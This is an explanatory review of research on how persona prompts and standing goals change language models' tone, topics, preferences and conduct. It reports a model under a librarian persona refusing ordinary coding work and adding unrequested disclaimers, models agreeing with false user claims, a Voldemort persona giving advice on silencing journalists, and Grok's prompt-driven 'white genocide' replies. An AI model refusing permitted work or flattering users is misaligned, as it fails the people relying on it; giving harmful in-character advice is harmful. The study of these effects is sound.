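# Persona and goal prompts in large language models: their effects on tone, topics and preferences

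## What persona prompts and standing goals are, and how they act on a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. Instructions placed before a conversation can therefore guide how the model behaves. A *system prompt* is a set of such instructions, usually written by a developer. The *persona prompt* is the part of the system prompt that describes who the model should be, such as its name, role, character or interests. The character the model then speaks as is its *persona*. A system prompt can also contain a *standing goal*, an aim for the model to pursue in every later turn, such as selling more of a product or keeping a patient on a treatment plan.

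A few sentences at the start of a prompt can make a model respond as a German teacher for beginners, and different ones can make the same model respond as a pirate, without retraining. The way text predictors were made into assistants helps explain why this works.

### From text prediction to the default Assistant

Building a model starts with pre-training. Engineers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that define its calculations, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of one. A model with only this training is called a base model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

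Predicting text well takes a fair amount of knowledge about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same is true of a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, so a base model learns to write many characters.

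A base model can already act as a crude assistant. If the input is a transcript in which an "Assistant" has answered several questions well, the most likely continuation is another good answer. In post-training, developers run the model on dialogues and adjust its weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the *default Assistant*, the helpful character a chat model shows when nobody has prompted a persona. In the view of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one persona from the many a base model can write. They distinguish this character from the AI system that produces its lines.

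Post-training leaves the other characters in the weights. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove some of them and found that standard methods worked poorly. One such method made Llama-3.1-8B much less able to reproduce its old impolite answers (the measure fell from 0.219 to 0.042). But when prompted to be impolite, the model produced different impolite answers, and its score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. The researchers' own method suppressed personas much more reliably but somewhat weakened the model's general abilities. An ordinary chat model still has these other characters, and a prompt can bring them out.

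### Where the prompt sits

A chat model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant), adds tokens to mark where turns begin, and joins the messages together, usually with the system message first. For many models, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

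The same guide includes a small persona experiment. The system message specifies a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model, Zephyr-7B, replies in thick pirate dialect that helicopters are not food and the answer is none. An assistant without the persona would presumably have given the same answer.

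Some models have no separate role for system messages. Google trained Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models with only two roles, user and model, and its *Gemma formatting and system instructions* advises developers to put system instructions in the first user message, before the question. Gemma 4 added a system role, according to *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

A prompt's position can affect how much authority it has. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, which in turn outrank text returned by tools. Gemma 3's format treats a persona sentence as part of the user's message, so the sentence doesn't have the rank of a system message. When a persona seems to affect one model more than another, part of the difference may be due to where the sentence was placed.

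### What changes when the prompt changes

Write *c* for the prompt, *h* for the conversation so far, *x* for the user's latest question and *y* for the reply. The system draws *y* from a probability distribution:

p(y | c, h, x) = p(y₁ | c, h, x) · p(y₂ | c, h, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | c, h, x, y₁, y₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given", and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the successive tokens of the reply. The prompt appears in every factor, so it affects every token. Changing *c* changes the distribution but not the model's weights, so if the developer deletes the persona, the next conversation starts from the default Assistant again.

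A single striking reply is weak evidence about a persona because it is only one sample from the distribution of possible replies. The important measure is how the whole distribution shifts. Li and colleagues, who use the same relation without the history term, score each reply from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses a persona and then take the expected score. With the same weights, that score can be near zero under the default prompt and high under a prompt that requests the persona.

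The history term includes the model's own earlier replies, which it wrote under *c*. After a few turns, the prompt therefore acts on the model both directly and through those replies.

An invented example shows the relation at work. A user asks: "Friends are coming over on Friday. What should I serve?"

- **No persona prompt.** The model suggests pasta and a big salad, perhaps with some cheese and olives to start, and asks about allergies.
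- **"You adore cheese."** The reply opens with delight at the chance of a cheese board, names a favourite Comté, and gets round to the main course late.
- **"Your goal is to increase cheese sales."** The reply may keep the default Assistant's even tone from beginning to end. It recommends fondue, suggests generous quantities, and mentions that a second cheese would keep well for the weekend.

Counting mentions of cheese would give the last two prompts about the same score. To distinguish them, the user has to say something to which liking cheese and selling it lead to different responses, for instance that the fridge is already full of cheese. A character who adores cheese can be happy about that and start planning how to use it up, while a model with the sales goal would still have reason to encourage another purchase. Real models may not separate the two so clearly. A model might respond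 to "You adore cheese" by pushing cheese on people, or answer the sales prompt in the voice of an excitable salesman, because enthusiasm and selling often go together in the text it learned from.

### Kinds of prompt text, kinds of effect

The two cheese prompts are of different kinds, and there are two other kinds. A *role or name* specifies who is speaking, such as a helpful AI assistant or an accountant for Americans living abroad. A *trait* is a disposition that applies to any subject, such as bluntness or curiosity. An *interest* ties the persona to a subject without giving it an outcome to pursue. A *standing goal* names an outcome, so it gives a reason to prefer one action over another even on subjects the persona has no feelings about.

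*Is He Extroverted?* (2026), a paper on simulating human users, uses a similar scheme of personality, beliefs, tastes, background and goals. Its goals are a person's current intentions, which may last only as long as a single task, whereas a prompt sets no end point for a standing goal.

Developers mix traits, roles and standing goals freely. One line in the collection that Neumann and colleagues assembled tells the model to answer "who are you" in a funny manner (a trait) while keeping to the idea that it is a health and wellness assistant (a role), and adds that "your goal is to make the user feel better every day" (a standing goal). If the resulting chatbot cheers people up, we can't tell from this line alone which part was responsible.

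Traits and interests can also lead to purposeful activity when the prompt contains no goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The persona text described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning, and set no task. The agents stacked blocks into towers, climbed hills and invented sports, including bowling; one spelled its name in cubes. The agents stated these short-lived aims for themselves as they went. The software told them to continue every time they stopped, so some activity was almost bound to follow, but the prompt did not specify what kind.

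On the other side are the effects. A prompt can change:

- tone, meaning how a reply sounds;
- the topics a model raises without being asked;
- stated preferences, meaning what the model says it likes, values or would choose;
- choices, in particular what the model picks when it must then carry out its pick;
- long-run conduct, over many turns of conversation or many steps of a task.

A persona or goal prompt may change a model's tone, topics or preferences without changing the others. The pirate persona appears to have changed only the tone, and a sales goal could change the recommendations without affecting the tone. A measurement of one effect is therefore poor evidence about the others.

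### What deployed prompts contain

Most experiments use a persona of a sentence or a paragraph. Deployed prompts are often much longer, and estimates of the share devoted to identity vary widely. Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 system prompts from official releases and public repositories and sorted their contents into seven topics: role and identity, capabilities, communication style, safety and compliance, deployment, values, and response quality. Role and identity accounted for over 40% of the sentence-sized chunks in prompts for single-purpose chatbots and over 25% in prompts for general-purpose ones. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 prompts from 62 vendors and found that identity and persona made up 2.9% of the words, compared with 58% for tools and protocols.

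These figures conflict less than they seem to. The first collection includes 1,107 prompts for small custom chatbots, which are built mainly around a role, while the second includes many prompts for coding agents, with long tool manuals. Neumann and colleagues also scored text against each topic separately, whereas Patsakis and colleagues assigned each paragraph only to its dominant topic, so they missed persona remarks in paragraphs about something else. Their classifier was right on only 35 of 48 test paragraphs, and most of their prompts are leaks or reconstructions. Even so, the persona in a large commercial product is probably a small part of a long technical document. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues found that the prompts Anthropic published averaged about 3,000 words and the leaked versions about 20,000. A one-line persona in a laboratory test competes with far less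 other text.

Small edits to a prompt can still matter, and they require no training. Neumann and colleagues report that xAI changed the prompt of its Grok chatbot repeatedly over one week in July 2025. It deleted a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, added a reworded version three days later, and then removed a passage that gave Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor".

Agent frameworks, which let a model use tools and work on a person's behalf over days or weeks, tend to keep the persona in its own file. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the framework OpenClaw keeps the persona, tone and behavioural boundaries in SOUL.md, the agent's name and self-description in IDENTITY.md, and the operating instructions in AGENTS.md. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the advice to "Disagree, prefer things, find stuff amusing or boring". OpenClaw's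 *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends including things like opinions, humour and a level of bluntness, and warns against writing a life story. Hermes Agent, another framework, also uses a file called SOUL.md. According to Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md*, Hermes Agent puts the file's contents word for word into the first slot of the system prompt, and users can add a ready-made character, such as a pirate or a hard-boiled detective, on top of it for a session.

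Despite its name, a SOUL.md is ordinary prompt text, part of *c*, but it can have considerable effects. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) varied only this file among agents that post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words, although there was only one agent per persona and the terse one had instructions to speak rarely. Unusually, the agent may be able to edit the file itself. OpenClaw's template invites the agent to update its own SOUL.md, so a sentence the model writes can become part of the prompt that shapes its later behavior. Wilson and colleagues withheld write permission to prevent this.

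### Activations, probes and steering

Researchers can study a model's internal computation as well as its replies. As the model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer. Activations depend on the preceding text as well as the weights, so a persona prompt can change how the model computes a reply without changing the weights.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, with the weights *w* and the constant *b* fitted on examples so that the sum predicts some property, such as how strongly a model favours an option. If the probe also works on examples it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may or may not use it.

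*Steering* tests whether a direction in activation space has a causal role in a model's behaviour. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether the behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the direction has a causal role, though a large enough multiple can also produce behaviour that no ordinary prompt would.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied these ideas to three open-weight models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, asked the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in role. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default Assistant to get a direction. Projecting a reply's activations onto that direction shows roughly how far the model has moved from its default character. The projection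 is a weighted sum, like a probe's, but its weights come from the subtraction. Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on an assigned role completely, to the point of no longer identifying as an AI. Steering them further often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking, whatever role the prompt had asked for.

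## Voice and claimed identity, and how far conduct follows

A model can speak as a character and claim the character's name without acting on the character's values. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately for Lord Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and, as a harmless comparison, Marie Curie.

### Separate scores for identity and values

The researchers tested many combinations of a model, a character and a method of getting the model to play that character, using the same 30 items for each combination. Each item consists of a short prompt or exchange and a scoring guide. GPT-4.1 sorted each reply into one of the guide's categories, and the item's score is the share of replies in the category of interest.

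Two overall scores, each from 0 to 1, combine eleven measures from these items. *Persona-adoption depth* covers identity. It rises when the model introduces itself as the character, doesn't say it is an AI, doesn't acknowledge playing a role, and keeps the identity when told to step out of character. It also depends on how the model describes its relationship to the default Assistant.

*Value drift* measures conduct. It rises when the model refuses fewer harmful requests, engages with them in character, gives way over a nine-turn conversation, or gives misaligned answers to two sets of questions about values (such as what it would do as ruler of the world). In the odder sixth component, the model writes some Python in character, and the tester then asks whether there are limits to its knowledge of the language. Value drift rises if the model claims the knowledge in the character's voice without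 conceding the anachronism.

### Four ways to make a Voldemort

To test how much the method of giving a model a persona matters, Berczi and colleagues made four versions of the same character (Voldemort) with the same model (GPT-4.1). For the first, they put 32 biographical questions and answers in the model's context. They made the second and third by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that changes a model's weights, and trained the third to become Voldemort only when the prompt contained certain tags. For the fourth, they used a short system prompt to tell the model that it was Voldemort and should speak in his voice and answer all later questions in character.

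All four versions gave his name when asked who they were, but they differed when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version with in-context examples refused to help. Both fine-tuned versions offered methods in fairly plain prose, and the prompted version gave its advice in the voice of a dark lord addressing a pupil. The scores show the same pattern, and the table adds a fifth version, whose prompt contained only the name.

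| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with tags as the trigger | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with name, voice and "in character" instruction | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the prompt gave only the name, the model still identified strongly as Voldemort, but value drift fell by more than two thirds. Most of the drift therefore depended on the instruction to answer everything in character. A model that gives villainous advice under that instruction is doing what the prompt asked, so the drift score of 0.64 partly measures obedience. The score was fairly stable across other wordings and judges. Prompts that kept a stay-in-character instruction but worded it differently scored from 0.56 to 0.66, and a second judge, Claude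 Haiku 4.5, gave 0.58 instead of 0.64.

No combination in the study had low adoption and high drift. Berczi and colleagues interpret this to mean that behaviour does not change unless the model adopts the identity. But nearly every combination was an attempt to install a named character, so the study had little chance of finding behaviour that changed without adoption.

### Whether a prompt can match training

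On GPT-4.1, the system prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure for both the Stalin and Voldemort personas. Berczi and colleagues conclude that a two-sentence prompt can establish a persona as deeply as fine-tuning does on models that readily take one on. A reader of the post objected that earlier work had found a large gap between prompting and proper training when someone tries to break the character, and asked whether model size explained the difference.

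In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered user prompts in character, and the researchers trained the small model to produce answers like those rather than its ordinary ones. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts in character, some of them reflections on itself and others conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

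They tested the result on 500 user prompts, adding one of eight instructions to drop the persona, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then used a classifier to predict from each reply which of the 11 personas the model had been assigned. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, and the paper calls prompting "particularly brittle". The fully trained models kept their personas best on average.

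A judge model also compared trained and prompted replies for coherence. It preferred the trained ones 89.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B. In another test, the conversation already contained an ordinary assistant reply and the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score for recognising the right persona, from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 after full training and from 0.66 to 0.84 after the first stage alone. This test included no prompted models, so it suggests that the second stage of training helps but has no bearing on the dispute about prompts.

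Prompted personas are brittle partly because the model follows instructions. One of the eight instructions tells the model to respond in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, so a prompted model that drops its persona is following the most recent request. A trained model that stays sarcastic has a more durable character but is worse at doing what the user asked.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) helps with the question of model size because it compares system prompts with fine-tuning on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The 15 personas were historical figures such as Darwin and typical people of past eras. The model took on the identity in 100% of replies with a system prompt and in 98.4% after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. But when a judge rated answers to open questions for being in character, the prompted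 model scored only 59.0 out of 100, while the fine-tuned model scored 86.8.

They also put a false belief from the persona's era into the model's mouth, for instance that light travels through the luminiferous aether, and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended such claims 14.2% of the time, and the prompted ones less often still. Models trained with the method of Maiya and colleagues defended them 62.3% of the time. Models that retracted a claim often stayed in character while doing so, which is about as clean a separation of voice from commitment as one could ask for. (The trained models also had the persona prompt during these tests, so the gap shows what training adds to a prompt.)

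Berczi and colleagues are probably right about claimed identity in large, permissive models. But they used fairly narrow fine-tuning as their comparison, and training aimed at a whole character appears to produce something that a prompt doesn't.

### Conduct that a harm score misses

Five of the six components of value drift record refusals or alignment scores, so the measure mainly detects movement towards harm. GPT-4.1 adopted the Curie persona deeply but showed almost no drift. That result doesn't show whether the model took up her interests, because the score would be the same if it steered every conversation towards radium or adopted only her name.

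The same limit applies to "Spiral", a mystical persona that GPT-4o can adopt after a short, self-referring seed text. Spiral scored 0.81 on adoption, refused all 40 harmful requests and got 96 out of 100 on one of the alignment tests. These results support the claim that it didn't become harmful, which is weaker than Berczi and colleagues' description of it as almost pure style. Spiral may have changed the subjects the model raised or the advice it gave on harmless matters, and no item in the score would have detected either change.

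The wording of the question also affects scores considerably. On the item about explaining away anachronisms, Voldemort's score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced a leading question, which supplies part of the answer, with an open one. On another item, which asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself, the score fell from 0.80 to zero. The published overall scores use the open versions, but most are based on only eight samples per prompt.

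A harmless persona can change conduct. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under several biographical prompts. One prompt, meant as a control for prompt length, described Linnea, a research librarian, and mentioned neither code nor declining work. In 55 of 60 replies, Opus included a disclaimer that it was a librarian, not a developer, and in 12 it wrote no code. One reply began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." Opus's average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 showed neither behaviour, and its share fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

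Salomon and colleagues noticed and counted this only after the fact, and it concerns one persona. Still, the value drift score would have been near zero for a model that turned down a fifth of its work, and a reader who relied on that score would have concluded that the persona changed only the model's voice.

### Running the same choice without the persona

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard a character pushes, which doesn't depend on harm. The researchers stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had models play the characters from there. At each choice with consequences, they ran the same model again without the persona, leaving it only the character's name, location and memories. A judge model rated both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by means such as force, threats or deception. The six models included GPT-5.5,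 Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all much newer than the ones in Personascope.

The characters' actions fell within the range their personas supported in 80 to 86% of choices, but in most of those choices the model acted just as forcefully without the persona. The persona both fitted the action and changed its strength in only 7% of choices for Gemini and 16 to 18% for the other models.

In interviews during the story, the characters described themselves accurately, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100 on knowledge, relationships and traits. One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for traits, but then backed away from a forceful act that her persona called for, as did the model without her persona.

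Across characters, interview scores did not predict how often the persona changed what the character did (rank correlations ranged from −0.22 to +0.09). This may be partly a ceiling effect, since the interview scores clustered around 90 and varied little. The five-step scale also misses any change that leaves the force of an action the same. For example, spending the evening in a laboratory and spending it at a dinner would probably count as the same step. The true share of changed choices could therefore be well above one in five, although chance variation between two runs of the same model inflates the estimate.

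### Differences between model families

Berczi and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they accept a persona. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adoption depth of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Haiku seldom refused the identity questions, but mostly answered them as the Assistant. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses personas, but they didn't test this.

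Haiku's adoption stayed shallow for all four characters, including Curie, so the villains' wickedness can't be the whole explanation. The score may also contribute, because several of its components fall whenever a model admits to being an AI or to playing a role. A model trained to be honest about that will score low however well it plays the part.

The pattern between model families reversed with the librarian persona. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the role to the point of turning down work, while GPT-5.5 ignored it. The tasks in that study were about code, and none required the model to deny being an AI. The two studies also used different Claude models and different prompts (two sentences in one, several paragraphs of biography in the other), so it isn't safe to generalise that Claude resists personas or that it adopts them.

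Two experiments on training suggest how such differences could arise. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a prompt for a careless, misleading medical persona cut a baseline model's average alignment score from 0.395 to 0.144. Training can make a model resist personas selectively. A model trained in beneficial traits resisted harmful personas more than the baseline did, but responded about as much to a helpful medical persona.

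*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right, made models less sensitive to persona prompts in general and worse at expressing a persona when asked to. Heavy use of such training might explain why GPT-5.5 wrote the code despite its "research librarian" persona, but nobody has shown that it does.

How well a model keeps to a persona depends on the character as well as the model. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, had five older open-weight models answer surveys, write essays and posts, and chat under assigned personas. The models expressed happiness and occupation consistently but had more trouble being antagonistic or careless, which the researchers attributed to a pull towards socially desirable answers. *Large language models underrepresent malice and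 overreport virtue* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, reaches a similar conclusion from survey answers.

### Sycophancy under everyday personas

Many developers tell a model to be enthusiastic or warm, which could make it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user who is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Alignment Floor*, a study of 1,800 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite. They wrote a short persona for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, plus a Skeptic, and compared these with no persona on five kinds of task. In the sycophancy task, the user confidently asserted something false.

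Each condition had only 20 such questions per model. Sonnet agreed with 3 of the 20 false claims under every condition except the neurotic persona, where it agreed with 4. Nova Lite agreed with 6 when it had no persona, 7 when agreeable, 8 when conscientious, 9 when open or neurotic, and 10 when extraverted. As the Skeptic, it agreed with 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned model keeps to a minimum standard whatever its persona, and that a weakly aligned model has no such minimum.

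The results are too weak to support such a strong conclusion. The paper reports a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the persona had no effect) of 0.17 for Nova's rise from 6 to 10 and 0.046 for the Skeptic's drop from 6 to 1. Both are one-sided, counting only differences in the observed direction. The two-sided values are about 0.33 and 0.09.

The paper relies instead on the fact that all five trait personas raised Nova's rate, and calculates a 3.1% probability of that happening by chance. This calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they share a single baseline of 20 questions. If the baseline count of 6 was low by chance, all five comparisons would be biased in the same direction. Sonnet's steady 3 out of 20 is somewhat reassuring, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The comparison also has only one model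 on each side, so any difference between Sonnet and Nova Lite could explain the result, not just the strength of their alignment training.

The Skeptic result is the most believable of the set, and its prompt includes the line "You don't accept claims at face value". As with Voldemort's stay-in-character clause, the largest effect came from a sentence that specifies what the model should do.

### Expert personas and accuracy

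People probably assign expert personas more often than any other kind, hoping for better answers, but the evidence that this works is poor. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* summarises tests of six models on graduate-level questions, in which an expert label gave no reliable gain in accuracy and a mismatched one led Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse questions it could have answered. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found lower scores on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, but gains in writing and in extracting information. Expert roles seem to help most when the manner of the answer matters. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,140 open questions and found that they helped with requests for advice, but that concepts were explained better without them. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended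 Task Execution* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that personas added expert depth but made models worse at avoiding fabrication and following instructions. The models also copied a role's register more readily than its perspective. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details, such as a name or "Your favorite color is green", significantly lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. That figure uses the worst name or colour for each task, so it overstates the typical effect.

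## Why assigned interests and pet topics appear where they do not belong

An irrelevant detail in a persona, such as a favourite colour, can also turn up in unrelated replies. Pet topics like this look much the same but have at least three causes. The model may treat any interest described in its prompt as something to mention, the prompt may instruct it to raise the topic, or a developer may have trained it on a persona whose habits spread to replies where nobody asked for the persona.

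Deleting text from the prompt helps tell these causes apart. If the topic goes away, the prompt at least partly caused it, and the prompt's wording should show whether it described an interest or gave an instruction. If the topic stays, the cause is probably in the weights or elsewhere in the conversation. Outsiders can seldom run this test on a commercial chatbot because they can't edit its prompt, so the evidence in most public cases is less direct.

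### Describing an interest is enough

*Persona overuse* means bringing assigned traits or interests into replies where the conversation gives no reason to. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, measured it on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which each speaker has a persona made up of short statements, such as one about a hobby. Small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek, along with the larger GPT-4.1, wrote the next reply in these conversations. GPT-4o labelled the topics of the partner's last message and of the reply.

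The researchers varied how much of the persona the prompt contained:

- *No*: none of it.
- *Match*: only the statements on the topic of the partner's last message.
- *+Noise*: the matching statements plus one on a different topic.
- *All*: the whole persona.

The average overuse scores, which run from 0 to 1, show that the models did not use their personas selectively. A model that did would write much the same reply under the last three settings, because the relevant statements are the same in each.

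| Persona in the prompt | Partner's topic is not in the persona | Partner's topic is in the persona |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.598 | 0.666 |
| Match | (same as No) | 0.753 |
| +Noise | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| All | 0.898 | 0.859 |

When the partner's topic matched nothing in the persona, the +Noise prompt contained exactly one statement, which was irrelevant. That statement accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 0.598 to 0.898.

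Models with no persona scored 0.598 even though they had no assigned interests to overuse. Much of that score comes from the formula. For each topic, it divides the number of mentions in the reply by the number in the partner's message, with an extra penalty for excess. It then averages over topics and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A reply that mentions only the partner's own topic, and only once, gets 0.5. Only a reply that mentions none of the listed persona topics gets 0, and a reply on a topic the partner never raised gets close to 1.

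The topics are also broad enough to come up in any friendly chat, and earlier turns of the conversation may already have revealed parts of the persona. In one check on Llama 3.1, 1,596 of 2,100 replies written without a persona prompt still contained some persona information. The rise of 0.3 is therefore more informative than the score of 0.898, which doesn't mean that 90% of replies misused the persona.

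Another measure, which counts the persona statements a reply implies and subtracts those it contradicts, supports the same conclusion. On unrelated turns, the average rose from 0.11 with no persona to 0.92 with the full persona, so a typical reply included roughly one extra fact about the speaker. In one example, the partner asked about knitting, the persona's favourite hobby, and Llama 3.1 mentioned the persona's tattoo in its answer.

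Shin and colleagues suggest that models treat a description as an instruction because developers train them to satisfy every condition in a prompt. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Fiction may also contribute, because an author who mentions a character's tattoo usually uses it later. The experiment's prompt also somewhat encouraged the models to bring up persona details, by instructing them to maintain the persona and allowing them to refer to its statements.

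These four models are old by now, and the more capable ones didn't obviously do better. GPT-4.1 scored 0.938 on unrelated turns with the full persona, compared with 0.801 for the small DeepSeek model. Claude Opus 4.8 added disclaimers to programming answers when given the librarian persona, which suggests that some much newer models have the same habit.

### Scoring whether a mention fits

A model can get a low overuse score by never mentioning its persona, which defeats the purpose of having one. Older measures of persona consistency have the opposite problem, because every mention raises the score. Shin and colleagues therefore propose a Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS), which compares the topics of the partner's message with the topics of the reply.

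Let *P* be the distribution of topics in the partner's message, *R* the distribution in the reply, and *M* the average of the two. Then:

PAS = 1 − √( ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(R‖M) )

Here D(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the sum of P · log₂(P/M) over all topics, including a dummy topic for messages that touch none of the persona's subjects.

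Suppose the partner talks only about hobbies, and the reply is half about hobbies and half about food. If we list the share for hobbies first and food second, the partner's topics are P = (1, 0), the reply's are R = (0.5, 0.5), and their average is M = (0.75, 0.25).

- D(P‖M) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415
- D(R‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ −0.292 + 0.5 = 0.208
- The average is about 0.311, and its square root is about 0.558.
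- PAS ≈ 1 − 0.558 ≈ 0.44

A reply entirely about hobbies would score 1, and one entirely about food would score 0. (The example uses base-2 logarithms, which also fit the published results. With natural logarithms no score could fall below about 0.17, and one of the published scores is 0.049.)

A model's overall score is the harmonic mean of two averages, one over turns where the persona is relevant and one over turns where it isn't, so it is low if either average is low. A model that never mentions its persona does well on the unrelated turns but gets a poor overall score because it does badly on the relevant ones.

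However, PAS is lower for replies that answer a question about hobbies and then ask what the other person likes to eat, although people often talk this way. It also correlates only weakly with human ratings. The correlation was 0.093 for 500 replies and 0.155 in a second round of 100, which was too few to distinguish the result from chance. The human raters in the second round hardly agreed with one another either. PAS is probably better than counting mentions, but small differences in the score mean little.

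### Turning the persona down

Shin and colleagues also tried to reduce overuse by steering the models' activations. They ran each model on the same conversations with the All prompt and with the Match prompt, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the differences. The result was a direction associated with irrelevant persona material, and they didn't need to generate any replies to find it. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction from the activations at one layer while the model ran.

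Steering Llama 3.1 reduced overuse from 0.917 to 0.743 and raised PAS from 0.049 to 0.301. Ordinary prompting reduced overuse much less, to 0.867 when the model was asked to reason step by step and 0.913 when it was asked to revise its own answer. In one case, the step-by-step reasoning itself brought up shopping, an irrelevant part of the persona, and the reply followed it. In 50 pairs of replies, student raters judged the steered one to use the persona more appropriately 76% of the time.

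It's less clear that the steered models became more selective. On turns where the persona was relevant, steering cut the average overuse score of the three open-weight models from 0.821 to 0.649. The same models averaged 0.646 on such turns with no persona prompt, and 0.735 when the prompt contained only the matching statements. PAS on these turns rose only slightly, from 0.422 to 0.441. The comparison is rough because the two experiments sampled replies differently, but it looks as if steering mostly weakened the persona's influence on all turns. That helps on unrelated turns, where replies usually shouldn't mention the persona.

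### An instruction to raise a topic

Users of the social network X can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, a question by tagging it in a post. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered many unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples, including questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and what a baseball player had earned. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a long reply on the same subject to someone who had asked about a picture of a dog.

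xAI confirmed the cause late the next day, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. xAI did not name the topic or the person, and the statement did not include the wording.

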